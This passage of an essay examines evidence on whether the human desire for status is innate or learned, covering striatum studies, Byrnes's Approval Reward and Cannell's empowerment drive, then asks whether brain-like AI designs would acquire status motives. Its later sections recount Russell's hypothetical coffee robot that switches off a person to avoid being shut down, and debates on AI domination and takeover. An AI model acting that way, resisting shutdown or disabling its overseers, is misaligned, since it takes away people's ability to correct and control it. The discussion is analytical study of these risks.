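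Because the experimenters set the payments, the study shows that changing the partner's pay changed the signal in the striatum. It does not show what the signal then does, such as whether it makes a person feel pleased or work harder. The data came from 33 men, who saw the partner's pay on a screen in a laboratory and had little else to compare themselves with.

Later experiments also linked activity in the striatum to doing better than someone else. Bault, Joffily and colleagues (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex and striatum mediate the influence of social comparison*, had people choose between lotteries and found more activity in the striatum when they won more than a counterpart. In *The envious brain* (2010), people who lost money while somebody else lost even more could show as much activity in the ventral striatum as people who had won. *Increased default mode network activation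 in depression and social anxiety* (2025) compared rounds in which only the participant was right with rounds in which both players were right. The participant's own result was the same in each, but the caudate (another part of the striatum) was more active when the other player was wrong.

Some follow-ups are less useful because they changed rank and earnings together. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *The Neural Circuitry of Reward Processing in Complex Social Comparison*, scanned 19 men who believed they were playing with two others. The ventral striatum was more active when a man earned more than at least one of the others, but he also earned more money on those rounds, between 60 and 120 yuan on average, compared with 30 on rounds when he earned the least. *P2 Manifests Subjective Evaluation of Reward Processing Under Social Comparison* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2022) had the same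 problem. Its 46 participants rated their satisfaction at 3.80 out of 5 when they were ahead and 2.69 when behind. They earned 20 or 40 yuan when ahead and only 10 when behind, so some of the difference is surely due to the money.

Yaple and Yu combined published brain-scan studies in a meta-analysis to find regions that are consistently active across them. They used 39 studies of money, with 1,231 participants, and 23 studies of status, with 572. A downward comparison is with someone worse off or lower in rank, and an upward comparison is with someone better off or higher. The paper's methods section reverses these definitions, but its abstract and discussion use them as given here. Some studies included results for both directions.

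| Comparison | Results combined | Regions that were consistently active |
|---|---|---|
| Money, downward | 21 | Orbitofrontal cortex, striatum on both sides, right precentral gyrus |
| Money, upward | 29 | Dorsal anterior cingulate, insula on both sides, two areas of the right parietal lobe |
| Status, downward | 13 | Right striatum |
| Status, upward | 20 | Orbitofrontal cortex, dorsomedial prefrontal cortex extending into the dorsal anterior cingulate |

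The striatum often responds to gains, and the anterior cingulate and insula often respond to losses. Yaple and Yu therefore see partial support for a common currency, meaning that the brain responds to outranking somebody much as it does to winning money, and to ranking below somebody much as it does to losing money. Responses to money and status overlapped in the right striatum for downward comparisons and in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex for upward ones.

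The striatal result for status is small, covering 22 voxels (the tiny cubes into which a scan divides the brain) compared with 714 for money on the same side. It held up in 83% of the checks that left out one study at a time, just above the researchers' threshold of 80%. The status studies also varied. Nine gave players high or low ranks in a task, while others had people look at profiles, dominant faces or body postures, and someone looking at a dominant face may not be comparing himself with anyone.

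Twenty-two of the 39 money studies used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. A player who receives a low offer has less than the proposer, but he also has less than he hoped for and may think the proposer has treated him badly, so a scan of that moment can't separate envy from disappointment or anger. It is also doubtful that the insula simply registers losses, because in the 2025 experiment it was active in downward comparisons as well as upward ones.

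### Why a signal in the striatum does not make comparison innate

The striatum responds to rewards whose value people have learned, such as money. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008) reports that winning money and gaining a good reputation activated overlapping areas in scans of 19 people. Because money is a learned reward, this overlap does not show that a good reputation is as basic a reward as food.

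Comparison could become rewarding in the same way. A child who finishes first in a race gets praise, and one who comes top of the class may get a treat. After enough of this, doing better would feel good before any praise arrives. Brain scans would look the same if the drive were innate, and people have had years of such lessons by the time researchers study them. The youngest sample with a reported age in Yaple and Yu's tables is 58 girls with an average age of 12.4.

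Inferring a motive from an active brain region, which researchers call reverse inference, also has a logical problem. Yaple and Yu warn that it affects their own conclusions. Suppose 80% of rewarding experiences activate the striatum, but 40% of unrewarding ones do too. If an experience is equally likely to be either, seeing the striatum active raises the chance that it was rewarding only from 50% to 67%. Besides responding to rewards, the striatum is involved in forming habits and in learning which actions lead to which results.

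The striatum responds to more than being ahead. In *Neural Correlates of Advantageous and Disadvantageous Inequity in Sharing Decisions* (Güroğlu, Will and Crone, 2014), people chose between an equal and an unequal split of money, and the ventral striatum was active when they chose the unequal split that made another person richer. *A neuronal reward inequity signal in primate striatum* reports that 34 of 152 cells recorded in monkeys reflected both the animal's own reward and the difference between its reward and another monkey's. Some of these cells tracked having less than the other monkey, and others tracked having more. One became less active as the animal's own reward grew and more active when the other monkey got more, which is hard to describe as pleasure in winning.

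Researchers haven't settled which social rewards, if any, are inborn. In *Defining Social Reward*, a review of 384 studies, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues describe two views. One is that people learn social rewards early in life because others supply food and shelter. The other is that people are biologically predisposed to like some social stimuli, such as happy faces and touch, neither of which involves comparing oneself with others. Byrnes has proposed a specific inborn circuit that would produce social feelings, but scans of adults who outdo their partners can't show whether the response comes from such a circuit or from ordinary learning.

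People also differ in how much they compare themselves with others. In *Intrinsic Functional and Structural Brain Connectivity in Humans*, Jung and Kim (2020) found that, among 42 young adults, those who compared themselves more had a weaker link between the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex. The correlation was −0.48 on the right side of the brain and close to zero on the left. The weaker link could come from genes, upbringing, or the habit of comparison itself.

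### Why should a reward depend on other people's results?

Whether people inherit the tendency or acquire it, it seems odd for reward to depend on comparison, because a meal contains the same energy whatever the neighbours are eating. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) treats why it would as a question about reinforcement learning. The paper starts from the premise that happiness is relative, depending both on what a person has come to expect and on the gap between what she has and the level she aspires to.

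A formula makes the second kind easier to examine. Martinez-Saito, Andraszewicz and colleagues (2022), in *Mine or ours?*, modelled a learner whose reward R mixes its own payoff x with its relative payoff, meaning x minus the average payoff m of the other players:

R = (1 − θ)x + θ(x − m)

The number θ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the comparison counts. Multiplying out gives a simpler form:

R = x − θm

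A learner with θ at 0 cares only about its own payoff, and one with θ at 1 cares only about the difference.

In the simple form, if nothing the learner does affects m, the action that gives the highest x also gives the highest R. A learner that could try every option under identical conditions would make the same choices with or without the comparison. So comparison can only be useful when the learner has incomplete information or when one agent's choices affect what others get.

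Learners usually have incomplete information. A farmer might use her old method in a wet year and harvest 60 sacks, then try a new method in a dry year and harvest 30. Her own harvests make the old method look twice as good, but her neighbours averaged 70 sacks in the wet year and 20 in the dry one. With θ at 1, she subtracts their average from her own harvest, so the old method scores 60 − 70 = −10 and the new one 30 − 20 = +10. The comparison leads her to the better method because her neighbours had the same weather, so subtracting their average removes its effect. If they also had better soil, she would blame her method for the effect of her poorer soil.

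Comparison can also make a learner explore when it would otherwise settle for a poor option. Suppose an animal knows one feeding place, which yields 4, and estimates every untried place at 0. If it judges the known place only by its own payoff, it never looks elsewhere. But if its neighbours average 7 and θ is 1, the known place scores 4 − 7 = −3, which is less than 0, so the animal explores. The neighbours' success is evidence that something better exists, and the comparison makes the animal act on it.

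People take more chances after falling behind. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Social comparison modulates the neural responses to regret and subsequent risk-taking behavior*, scanned 30 people who opened a row of boxes one at a time. Seven boxes held gold and one held a devil that wiped out the round's winnings. After a round in which they had collected less than another player, participants tended to open more boxes in the next. Their result relative to the other player predicted this change more strongly than the share of the available gold they had collected (coefficients of −0.56 and −0.31). The right ventral striatum was also less active the worse they had done by comparison. The screen had already shown them where the devil was, and the other player's gold did not reduce their own winnings, so the result mostly reflects being behind. Participants may still have learned something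 from how many boxes the other player, a fellow student, had opened.

The brain may also judge rewards against other people's because a nerve cell can fire only so fast, so it can't give a distinct response to every possible outcome. Suppose a reward signal has just five levels and has to cover harvests from 0 to 100 sacks. Each level then spans 20 sacks, and harvests of 62 and 68 get the same score. If the signal covers only the range from 50 to 75, each level spans 5 sacks and the two harvests get different scores. The signal is therefore more useful when it is centred on the outcomes that are currently likely, and the neighbours' harvests are a good guide to those, especially after conditions change. The drawback is that the same 62 sacks will score near the top when everybody else is poor and at the bottom when everybody else gets 100.

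All three arguments assume that others face similar opportunities to the learner's, which is often false among people. They also don't explain why comparison would be innate, since a learner could pick up the habit of watching its neighbours because it helps.

The others' average payoff may not be the right thing to subtract from a person's own. In Du and colleagues' experiment, the participant received 20 yuan in some rounds while the two others received either 50 each or 40 and 60. Subtracting the others' average gives −30 in both cases, but participants were slightly more dissatisfied when the others both received 50, with a score of 0.88 against 0.82, where higher means less satisfied.

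### What comparison costs

Habituation alone is enough to make satisfaction fade, because it shrinks the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Suppose a pay rise adds a reward of 1 every month, and each month the learner's expectation moves halfway towards the actual reward. By the fourth month, the error is an eighth of its original size. To keep the error at 1, the reward would have to increase by 0.5 every month indefinitely.

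There is evidence that momentary happiness follows prediction errors more closely than rewards. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) gave people a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to the probability of getting it, so their effects could be separated. Happiness followed errors in people's expectations about the probabilities, which they needed for learning, and did not follow information irrelevant to learning. Participants gave these ratings during a laboratory task, and satisfaction with life as a whole may work differently.

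Comparison is a second reason why higher pay may bring little extra reward. If everyone's pay goes up by 10, R = x − θm rises by only 10 × (1 − θ), which is zero when θ is 1. Relative payoffs, meaning each person's pay minus the average of the others', always add up to zero across a group. Three people who earn 10, 20 and 30 have relative payoffs of −15, 0 and +15. If everyone's pay doubles, these become −30, 0 and +30. The poorest person then has twice the money but feels worse if she cares only about the comparison.

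Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan warn that shifting expectations and comparisons can together produce a cycle of endless wants that leaves people miserable in good circumstances. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, a 2024 review, traces a similar pattern to dopamine cells, which respond to rewards that are better than predicted. An animal that seeks this response keeps looking for improvement, which is useful, but it is rarely content. The review also blames this mechanism for greed and overconsumption that endanger civilisations. The firing of single cells is limited evidence for a claim about whole societies, and the explanation leaves out the laws, prices and customs that also affect how much people consume.

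Comparing oneself with others can even be bad for survival. Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, ran six simulations in which agents with different kinds of well-being evolved in different environments. One trait, which lowered an agent's well-being when its neighbours did well, harmed survival more when food was scarce than when it was plentiful. Dissatisfied agents in a poor environment may use up energy they can't replace by searching for better options that don't exist. The result is evidence against any claim that evolution would favour comparison everywhere.

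Comparison with others can also harm the group. In the experiment by Martinez-Saito and colleagues, 50 students played a fishing game, and some of them shared a lake with two other players. On each turn a player took one, two or three fish and earned money for each. Participants learned that the stock would hold steady if the three players took six fish between them, and shrink if they took more. The rest played the same game, except that the missing fish had migrated to other lakes. The modelling suggested that, in the shared version, comparison with the other players encouraged people to take too many fish.

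Here a player's choice affects the others' results, so comparing herself with them can change which choice is best. If she leaves a fish in the lake, a rival may catch it. She then has one fish fewer, and if she compares herself with the others, the average she measures herself against also rises. The two other players were recordings from an earlier session, and after exclusions the brain data came from 22 people in the shared version and 24 in the private one, so the estimate of how much comparison contributed is rough.

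## Is the want for status built into the brain or learned?

People will pay for rank that brings them no other benefit, and the striatum responds when they outdo someone else, but neither finding shows where the desire for status comes from. Many evolutionary psychologists hold that natural selection gave people this desire, or specialised mental machinery for pursuing status. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks instead that a general drive to influence the world is enough to explain it, because status is a form of influence. Byrnes thinks that people have an inborn drive to win the approval of those who matter to them, which leads to status-seeking, among other things.

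### An evolved desire for status

Buss, Durkee and colleagues (2020) argue that selection would have favoured "status-striving and status-evaluating mechanisms" because rank brought benefits. According to the coalitional value theory of Winegard and colleagues (2020), people evolved a mechanism of this kind for judging how much each person adds to a coalition. They defer to those who add more than they do and assert themselves over those who add less. If a hunting party has five good archers and nobody who can track, a tracker should get more deference than a sixth archer.

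A hunter could be good at judging who deserves deference without wanting to receive it, so the theory also needs a motive for seeking status. For this, Winegard and colleagues rely on evidence that status striving is a fundamental human motive, and Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2022) cite work that describes the pursuit of respect and admiration in the same way. But a strong and widespread motive can still be learned, as the desire for money is.

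An animal could also inherit a bodily response to rank without wanting rank itself. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that high rank protects most social mammals from stressful events, so high-ranking animals' bodies put less energy into the stress response and more into growth and immunity.

Byrnes cites *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), by Hanson and Kevin Simler, for the view that people mostly act to raise their future prestige. On this view, people also deceive themselves about their motives, because a donor who sincerely believes in his own kindness makes a better impression than one who knows he is showing off. As its subtitle, *Hidden Motives in Everyday Life*, suggests, the book is mainly about what people want, not how brains come to want it. Byrnes objects to the book's specialised mechanism, an evolved instinct for self-deception, but someone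 could reject that instinct and still believe in an inborn desire for status.

Simler and Hanson point out that people know why they flinch but not why they laugh, and they think this ignorance needs a special explanation. Byrnes replies that people start out ignorant of everything and that the purpose of laughter is harder to work out than the purpose of flinching. Self-deception also makes the prestige theory hard to test. If a man says he isn't trying to impress anyone, a supporter of the theory can treat his denial as self-deception.

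### The grounding problem

Byrnes objects more generally to any theory that makes status itself an inborn goal. His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls the part of the brain that learns from scratch, including the cortex and striatum, the "Learning Subsystem". Inborn drives belong to the hardwired "Steering Subsystem", which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. A person's knowledge of other people is in the Learning Subsystem, so it has to connect somehow to the inborn drives before an insult can hurt.

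If Rita makes a remark about politics that implies Tom is stupid, Tom understands it through concepts he has learned, such as Rita, politics and sarcasm. Each concept is a pattern of connections between brain cells, and nothing labels any pattern "insult". Another person would store the same ideas in different cells, and neither was born with these patterns. The genome therefore can't contain an instruction to connect those particular cells to a feeling of shame. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem.

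Byrnes compares it to training an image-recognition program on pictures that somebody else will choose. A programmer can change how the program learns, but he thinks no change to the training code could make the finished program confused about the tyres of one Toyota model and nothing else. The part of the program that deals with those tyres doesn't exist until training creates it.

Status is an especially difficult case because it takes many forms. Byrnes imagines a person named Bob who wants to sit at the popular table during lunch and daydreams during dinner about being a film star. An observer can describe both as status-seeking, but Bob may have no concept, even an unspoken one, that connects them. If so, his brain contains nothing that a status goal could refer to.

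The argument depends on the claim that most of the brain learns from scratch, and Byrnes admits that the puzzle could be a reason to reject it. Even if the claim is right, the genome may be able to get around the problem when a simple cue is available. Goslings learn to follow a conspicuous object that they see between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother, though a boot or a box will do. Byrnes sketches a mechanism for this that he considers plausible but not established. A crude inborn detector would respond to anything roughly mother-like and, during those hours, train one output of the learning system to recognise whatever is in view. The training would then stop, leaving the gosling's inborn circuits with a dedicated signal for its mother, although nothing in its genes describes her.

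The same trick could work for some kinds of rank. A rival that backs away is easy to detect, so a hen could have an inborn want for others to give way. Prestige is harder to detect, because a teenager can earn it on an internet forum where nobody sees a face. The grounding problem therefore allows for inborn status drives, but only ones that start from something a simple circuit can detect.

### A general drive for influence

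Cannell avoids the problem by leaving status out of the genome altogether. He thinks hunger, thirst and similar drives are too quickly satisfied to train a whole brain. On his account, the main learning system rewards curiosity and empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. The usual measure is the mutual information between the agent's action A and the later state of the world S:

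I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about what will happen, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Suppose Nadia asks her team to take on one of four projects, chosen with equal probability. If the team ignores her and picks at random, the uncertainty is 2 bits both before and after she asks, so her empowerment is 0. If the team always does what she asks, her empowerment is 2 bits. If the team obeys half the time and otherwise picks at random from all four, the remaining uncertainty is about 1.55 bits and her empowerment is about 0.45 bits.

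If a promotion takes Nadia from half-obedience to full obedience, it more than quadruples her empowerment, so an agent that seeks empowerment should want the promotion even if its reward function doesn't include rank. Cannell thinks this happens to children. Once children have learned how their parents and friends behave, they next have to learn to influence them, which is so difficult that it takes up much of their later learning. He thinks the same drive explains why people play, take up unfamiliar games and quickly learn to value money.

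In an online exchange with Cannell, Byrnes reversed the causal order. He thinks people want influence partly because they want status, and that almost any other drive would also make them want influence, because influence helps people get most things. People don't breathe in order to keep their options open, even though breathing does that. Similarly, status increases influence, but that doesn't show that people seek status for that reason.

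Byrnes also cited other animals with status hierarchies and status drives, such as the Arabian babbler, a bird. This is weak evidence, since animals can form a ranking without wanting rank. Cannell recalled that lobsters have a simple detector of social status based on the chemical serotonin, and suggested that it is useful because rank predicts an animal's future options. But if such a detector feeds into reward, it is an innate drive for rank, which a theory that relies on general learning alone was not supposed to need.

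They also disagreed about what directs a learner's attention towards people. Byrnes argued that a curious agent might spend its life studying Rule 110, a simple computer rule that produces endlessly complicated patterns, and ignore people. He thinks infants therefore need an inborn pull towards faces and speech. Cannell replied that adults talk around infants so much that any competent learner would pick up speech anyway, and that an inborn detector would only speed this up. He added that empowerment would not lead an agent to fixate on Rule 110, because it rewards effects on the world. But he said that some data from Atari games and Minecraft fit other kinds of intrinsic motivation better than empowerment, and that he was unsure which best describes human learning.

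Cannell's main argument is that one general drive is simpler than a list of special ones. But he accepts that people have some inborn circuitry for empathy. If Byrnes is right that the same circuitry also makes approval rewarding, then the circuitry Cannell already accepts is enough to give status-seeking an inborn source.

The best evidence against Cannell would be people who give up influence for status, for example by leaving a powerful but obscure job for a famous one with no authority. A review posted under the essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* claims that people seek status at the cost of general empowerment, but gives no measurements. Cannell could also answer that people learned to value status when it brought influence, and kept valuing it after it stopped doing so.

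### Approval Reward, step by step

Byrnes proposes Approval Reward, an inborn reward that would lead to status-seeking without requiring a concept of status. Suppose Carla admires Ahmed, and he turns and looks at her. Eye contact, faces and voices are simple cues that inborn circuits can detect, and they make Carla more alert. They also tend to occur when Ahmed is thinking about her.

Carla then recognises that Ahmed is pleased. Byrnes thinks she can do this because her learned concept of happiness is partly the same whether it applies to her or to Ahmed. Her inborn circuits can detect her own happiness and learn which patterns in the cortex go with it. When Ahmed's happiness activates some of those patterns, the circuits get a rough reading of his feelings. Byrnes suggests that the amygdala does some of this learning and that the brainstem helps by directing attention and adjusting how fast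 the brain learns.

A circuit then turns that reading into reward. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes compassion as Carla wanting Ahmed to feel pleasure, and the drive to feel liked or admired as Carla wanting him to feel pleasure when he thinks about her. The first leads to the second because the circuit is most active at moments such as eye contact, when Ahmed is very often thinking about Carla. Her brain therefore learns that it is good when he thinks well of her.

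Finally, imagining the scene becomes rewarding too. Carla doesn't have to see Ahmed smile, because the thought of him hearing about her success activates some of the same patterns and gives a weaker version of the reward. Byrnes guesses that some people do this thousands of times a day without noticing, and he explains pride this way. When someone important to him praises one of his blog posts, he wants to reread it at once, and he suspects he is imagining that person enjoying each paragraph.

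Other people don't all matter equally. In Byrnes's model, the strength of the reward depends on how alert the other person makes us and on where they fall on a scale from enemy to friend. A toy formula shows how this might work:

R = f × a × v

Here f runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, a is arousal from 0 to 1, and v is the other person's feeling, from −1 for bad to +1 for good. If an admired friend (f = 0.8, a = 0.5) is delighted with Carla, R is 0.4. If a stranger (f = 0.1, a = 0.2) is equally delighted, R is only 0.02. If a hated rival (f = −0.8, a = 0.5) is furious with her, the two minus signs cancel and R is again 0.4, so Carla enjoys the rival's fury as much as her friend's delight.

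Byrnes has a separate name for each combination:

| The other person is | Their feelings in general | Their feelings about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy Reward: their happiness is pleasant | Approval Reward: their good opinion is pleasant |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is pleasant | Provocation Reward: their anger is pleasant |

The formula simplifies his model. He thinks friends and enemies may activate separate groups of cells that inhibit each other, as the cells for hunger and fullness do. Someone who goes from slight friend to slight enemy might then provoke a reaction that differs in kind as well as in sign.

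### What follows from one drive

Approval Reward could explain why people want credit from friends they have helped and want to avoid blame for harm they have caused. It could also explain why people seek status, since someone whom others generally like or admire gets good reactions wherever she goes, and why they follow norms, since they expect their friends and idols to approve. Byrnes notes that 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds, whose approval matters to them, and ignore or deliberately flout the tastes of 40-year-olds.

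Some people think prestige is the real goal behind all three. On this view, a man enjoys bringing Zoe good news because she will admire him more in future. Byrnes thinks her happiness at that moment is rewarding in itself and her later admiration is a side effect. He admits that the two theories predict nearly the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when pride and standing conflict, for example when someone defends a principle although everyone around her will scorn her for it. She may be acting for the imagined approval of a dead teacher or a film character, neither of whom can raise her status.

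Approval Reward would explain only the desire for prestige. Byrnes thinks the desire for dominance has a separate source, possibly an inborn drive to feel feared, which he has described in less detail. If he is right, a bully and a popular teacher want different things, even if each has the highest rank in their group.

Whether Approval Reward counts as a status motive depends on whether admiration is a benefit of rank or part of rank itself. A person with this drive would give up coins to be admired by people she likes, even if the admiration brought her nothing else. But she should have much less desire to come first if nobody she likes knows or cares. Since prestige consists largely of other people's good opinion, she wants that kind of rank for itself, but not every kind.

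No one has identified the circuit. *Social drives 1* describes the circuit's groups of cells in the hypothalamus and brainstem as hypothetical, and Byrnes has said that the friend and enemy cells are probably among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that nobody has studied. In his favour, rodent experiments show that small groups of hypothalamic cells can control inborn social reactions. The hypothesis also explains many everyday behaviours with one mechanism. But he devised its later parts with those behaviours in mind, so the behaviours aren't independent tests of it, and he accepts that there could as easily have been two, three or seven circuits.

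### Can approval get punishment started?

People follow norms and also punish those who break them. A reader of Byrnes's proposal pointed out that Approval Reward might keep this punishment going but couldn't start it. If everybody already knows that people who value honesty get angry at liars, Carla can win approval by scolding a liar, because it shows that she values honesty. But if nobody has ever punished a liar, no one would see her scolding as a sign that she values honesty, so it wouldn't win her approval.

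Byrnes replied with a two-step model. At first, people quarrel for reasons unrelated to approval. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth argues for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth towards the enemy end of the scale, and Alice gets angry and may punish her. Everyone who sees such quarrels learns that people get angry at those who do things they dislike.

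Anger can then signal what a person values. Suppose Carol admires Doris, who loves honesty, and Ella tells a lie. If Carol gets angry with Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol loves honesty too, and Carol expects this to please Doris. Carol can therefore get Approval Reward by punishing Ella, even if the lie did Carol no harm. The same reasoning could explain why people punish harmless offences, such as wearing the wrong jeans.

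The reader thought this plausible but wanted to know how the brain moves someone from friend to enemy. Byrnes said he hadn't worked that out in detail. His reply answers the objection only if some unspecified mechanism can turn a sister Alice loves into an enemy over a meal, at least briefly. The reply does show that a drive for approval can produce behaviour it would never have started alone.

### Did evolution aim people at status?

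AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its designers intended. They often cite people as a warning, because natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, yet people use contraception. The essay about social status argues that status is an exception to this mismatch between what selection favoured and what people pursue, because people still seek status in careers and cultures unlike anything their ancestors knew.

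The essay's author later called it badly written and defended a narrower claim, that evolution can make an abstract concept into a long-term goal. He contrasts status with sexual attraction. Many men find certain physical features attractive even when they learn that a woman is infertile, so selection seems to have given them preferences for visible signs of fertility rather than for fertility itself. He can't list similar signs for status, because its markers vary so much between cultures and keep changing.

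Byrnes thinks the essay mistakes the result for the goal. The reward begins with people who are physically present and spreads to similar situations, such as praise on an internet forum, without needing a concept of status. This works because one person's happiness resembles another's. He doubts that the same process could make people want to spread their genes, because genetic success is not a feeling they can recognise in anyone.

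Other critics asked whether "status" means anything definite here. The essay itself raises the worry that people call something status only after seeing that humans pursue it. For example, a man could be seeking status by spending the evening with friends, which can improve his standing among them, or by staying at work, which can improve his career. A defender replied that the idea still rules out a lot, because most possible actions don't raise anybody's status. But the most serious objection, from another critic, is that nobody has defined status precisely enough to check whether people aim at it. People plan for years to get a promotion, which shows that they can pursue a distant goal, but not that promotion, popularity and fame are the same goal.

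Byrnes also suggested a future case that would distinguish the theories. If people became addicted to flattering digital friends, they would get the feeling of approval without gaining rank. Approval Reward is compatible with such an addiction, whereas people who wanted status itself should lose interest once they realised the flattery didn't improve their standing.

### What would tell the accounts apart

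Experimenters could run simpler versions of that case now. The table gives the choices that each account predicts if people's past learning has no effect:

| Choice offered | Inborn desire for status | General drive for influence | Approval Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a rank that only the player will know | Pays | Doesn't pay | Pays a little, through imagined approval |
| Secret influence or powerless admiration | Admiration | Influence | Admiration |
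| Beat a stranger in front of friends or of enemies | Either audience will do | Whichever audience is more useful | Friends, unless winning would anger the enemies |

The last row is the most informative, because only Approval Reward predicts that the value of an opinion changes sign depending on how the player feels about the person who holds it. An experimenter would have to make sure neither audience could help or harm the player later. Even then, a single session with adults can't rule out a learned habit.

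Differences between people may help test whether a single circuit produces these social rewards. Byrnes thinks low bodily arousal is the root cause of sociopathy, and in his model it weakens all the rewards in the friend-and-enemy table at once. People with low arousal should therefore care less about praise, blame and others' suffering, but get just as hungry as anyone else. If some of them cared intensely about admiration yet felt no sympathy, that would count against a single circuit. The test has to measure the desire for admiration separately from the desire for power, since someone with little interest in approval may still want to be feared.

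Twin studies are of limited use here. If identical twins resembled each other in ambition more than fraternal twins did, genes would probably be involved, but those genes might affect arousal or general curiosity rather than a status drive. Byrnes suspects that most personality differences between adults in the same culture reflect inborn differences, and that people gradually settle into ways of life that suit them. Genes could therefore act through learning, because a child who enjoys praise more will seek it more often and get better at earning it.

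The clearest test would be for researchers to find a group of cells that responds when a familiar companion reacts well to an animal, silence those cells, and measure how much food the animal would then give up for the companion's attention. Approval Reward predicts that the animal would give up less, while its appetite and its interest in controlling its surroundings stayed the same. If it lost interest in controlling its surroundings too, the cells would look more like part of a general learning system.

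## Which brain-inspired designs would acquire status motives from social training?

Some scientists would say that none of them would, unless a designer put the motive in. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued this in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015). He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, which is separate from having that goal. He traces despots' goals to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. In his view, people who expect robots to depose their masters are projecting a "parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and few of them imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate. He also doubts that anyone will have a lasting commercial reason to copy a whole human mind, since many human motives, such as attracting a mate, are of no use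 in a device that drives a car.

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar argument in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal survive but don't make it want to dominate. Animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Zador and LeCun cite female Asian elephants, which live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and orangutans, which live mostly alone and whose females don't seek dominance. Males of both species sometimes fight over mates, so they conclude that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

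These examples show that an intelligent animal need not seek rank. They are weaker evidence that testosterone explains which animals do, because female baboons also have ranks, and higher-ranking females eat more. All three writers also focus mainly on dominance. But wanting to be admired is a status motive too, and an agent could have it without wanting to overthrow anyone.

### Dominating without wanting rank

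The best-known reply comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a 2019 online exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He describes a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. If the coffee is worth 10, the robot's expected reward is 9.9 if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it presses it. It therefore presses the button, even though nobody gave it a desire for power or survival.

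Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 5% chance of capture before the coffee arrived, the robot would expect only 9.5 and should leave the button alone. Russell answered that he had claimed only that pressing was optimal in his toy problem, and that this was enough to show that dangerous behaviour doesn't require built-in emotions. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) complained that both sides had missed the useful question. He wanted to know how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an AI learns to seek it, given what we believe about its environment and likely goals.

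LeCun's main reply was that designers would have to be foolish to build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. He added that the robot's wish to survive would vanish once it had delivered the coffee, and that goals adopted as a means to something else are much weaker than hardwired ones. As evidence, he said that orangutans don't dominate one another. But orangutans are solitary and have little to gain from dominating others, so their indifference to rank doesn't show how strong a learned or calculated drive could be in an animal that would gain from dominance.

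Russell's robot disables a person without having a status motive. It would give up nothing for rank that didn't help it fetch the coffee, so it fails the test for a status motive. A commenter on *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun's later remarks, compared this to people poisoning ants in their homes. Most of these people have no instinct for killing ants and take no pleasure in it. Another commenter, who had run several companies, said he had never wanted to dominate anybody and had only tried to do a good job.

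An AI might take control of others without any interest in status. One that did care about status might spend its effort trying to be the most admired reviewer in a group of programs and never take control of anyone.

### Why LeCun's argument offers less comfort about social minds

LeCun went further in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), saying that the desire to dominate has to be hardwired, as it is in humans, baboons, chimpanzees and wolves. He called the desire to dominate, submit or otherwise gain status "specific to social species" and said this is why orangutans lack it. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he is still not worried about the wider danger.

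An assistant that answers one person's questions and then forgets the conversation is somewhat like an orangutan, which lives mostly alone. A thousand agents that train together, remember one another and depend on one another's help are more like baboons, which live in groups. If living among others makes a desire for status useful, LeCun's list of species is a reason to examine the agents more closely than the assistant for status motives.

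He could fairly answer that "social species" refers to an animal's ancestry, not its upbringing. Baboons, he would say, want rank because selection built that desire into their ancestors over many generations. A machine trained among others has a social upbringing but no social ancestry. But an emulation inherits the ancestry of the person it copies. Designers might also write social rewards into a machine, or train agents by keeping those that outperform the rest, which is a form of selection.

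The safeguards LeCun prefers may supply part of the motive for status. In the 2019 debate he said that people's desire for social acceptance helps make them behave well, and that AI systems will need objectives their handlers can adjust by training, much as parents teach children. If designers took the parallel with people literally and gave a machine a desire for acceptance, they would come close to giving it Byrnes's Approval Reward, and with it a reason to seek status.

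Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes LeCun as saying that AI assistants will have "hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". A drive to submit to people wouldn't determine which of two assistants gives way to the other. Each might also compete to be the assistant its user trusts most.

### What each design would need

The four designs differ in where a status motive could come from and in whether it would last.

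| Design | What would have to be true | If rank stopped bringing other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation of a person | The person had the motive, and the model includes the circuits and chemistry behind it | An inborn motive would last and a learned one would fade |
| Brain-like learner with human-like social rewards | Its social rewards respond to other agents, and admiration is scarce enough to compete for | The motive would last where rank still brought admiration |
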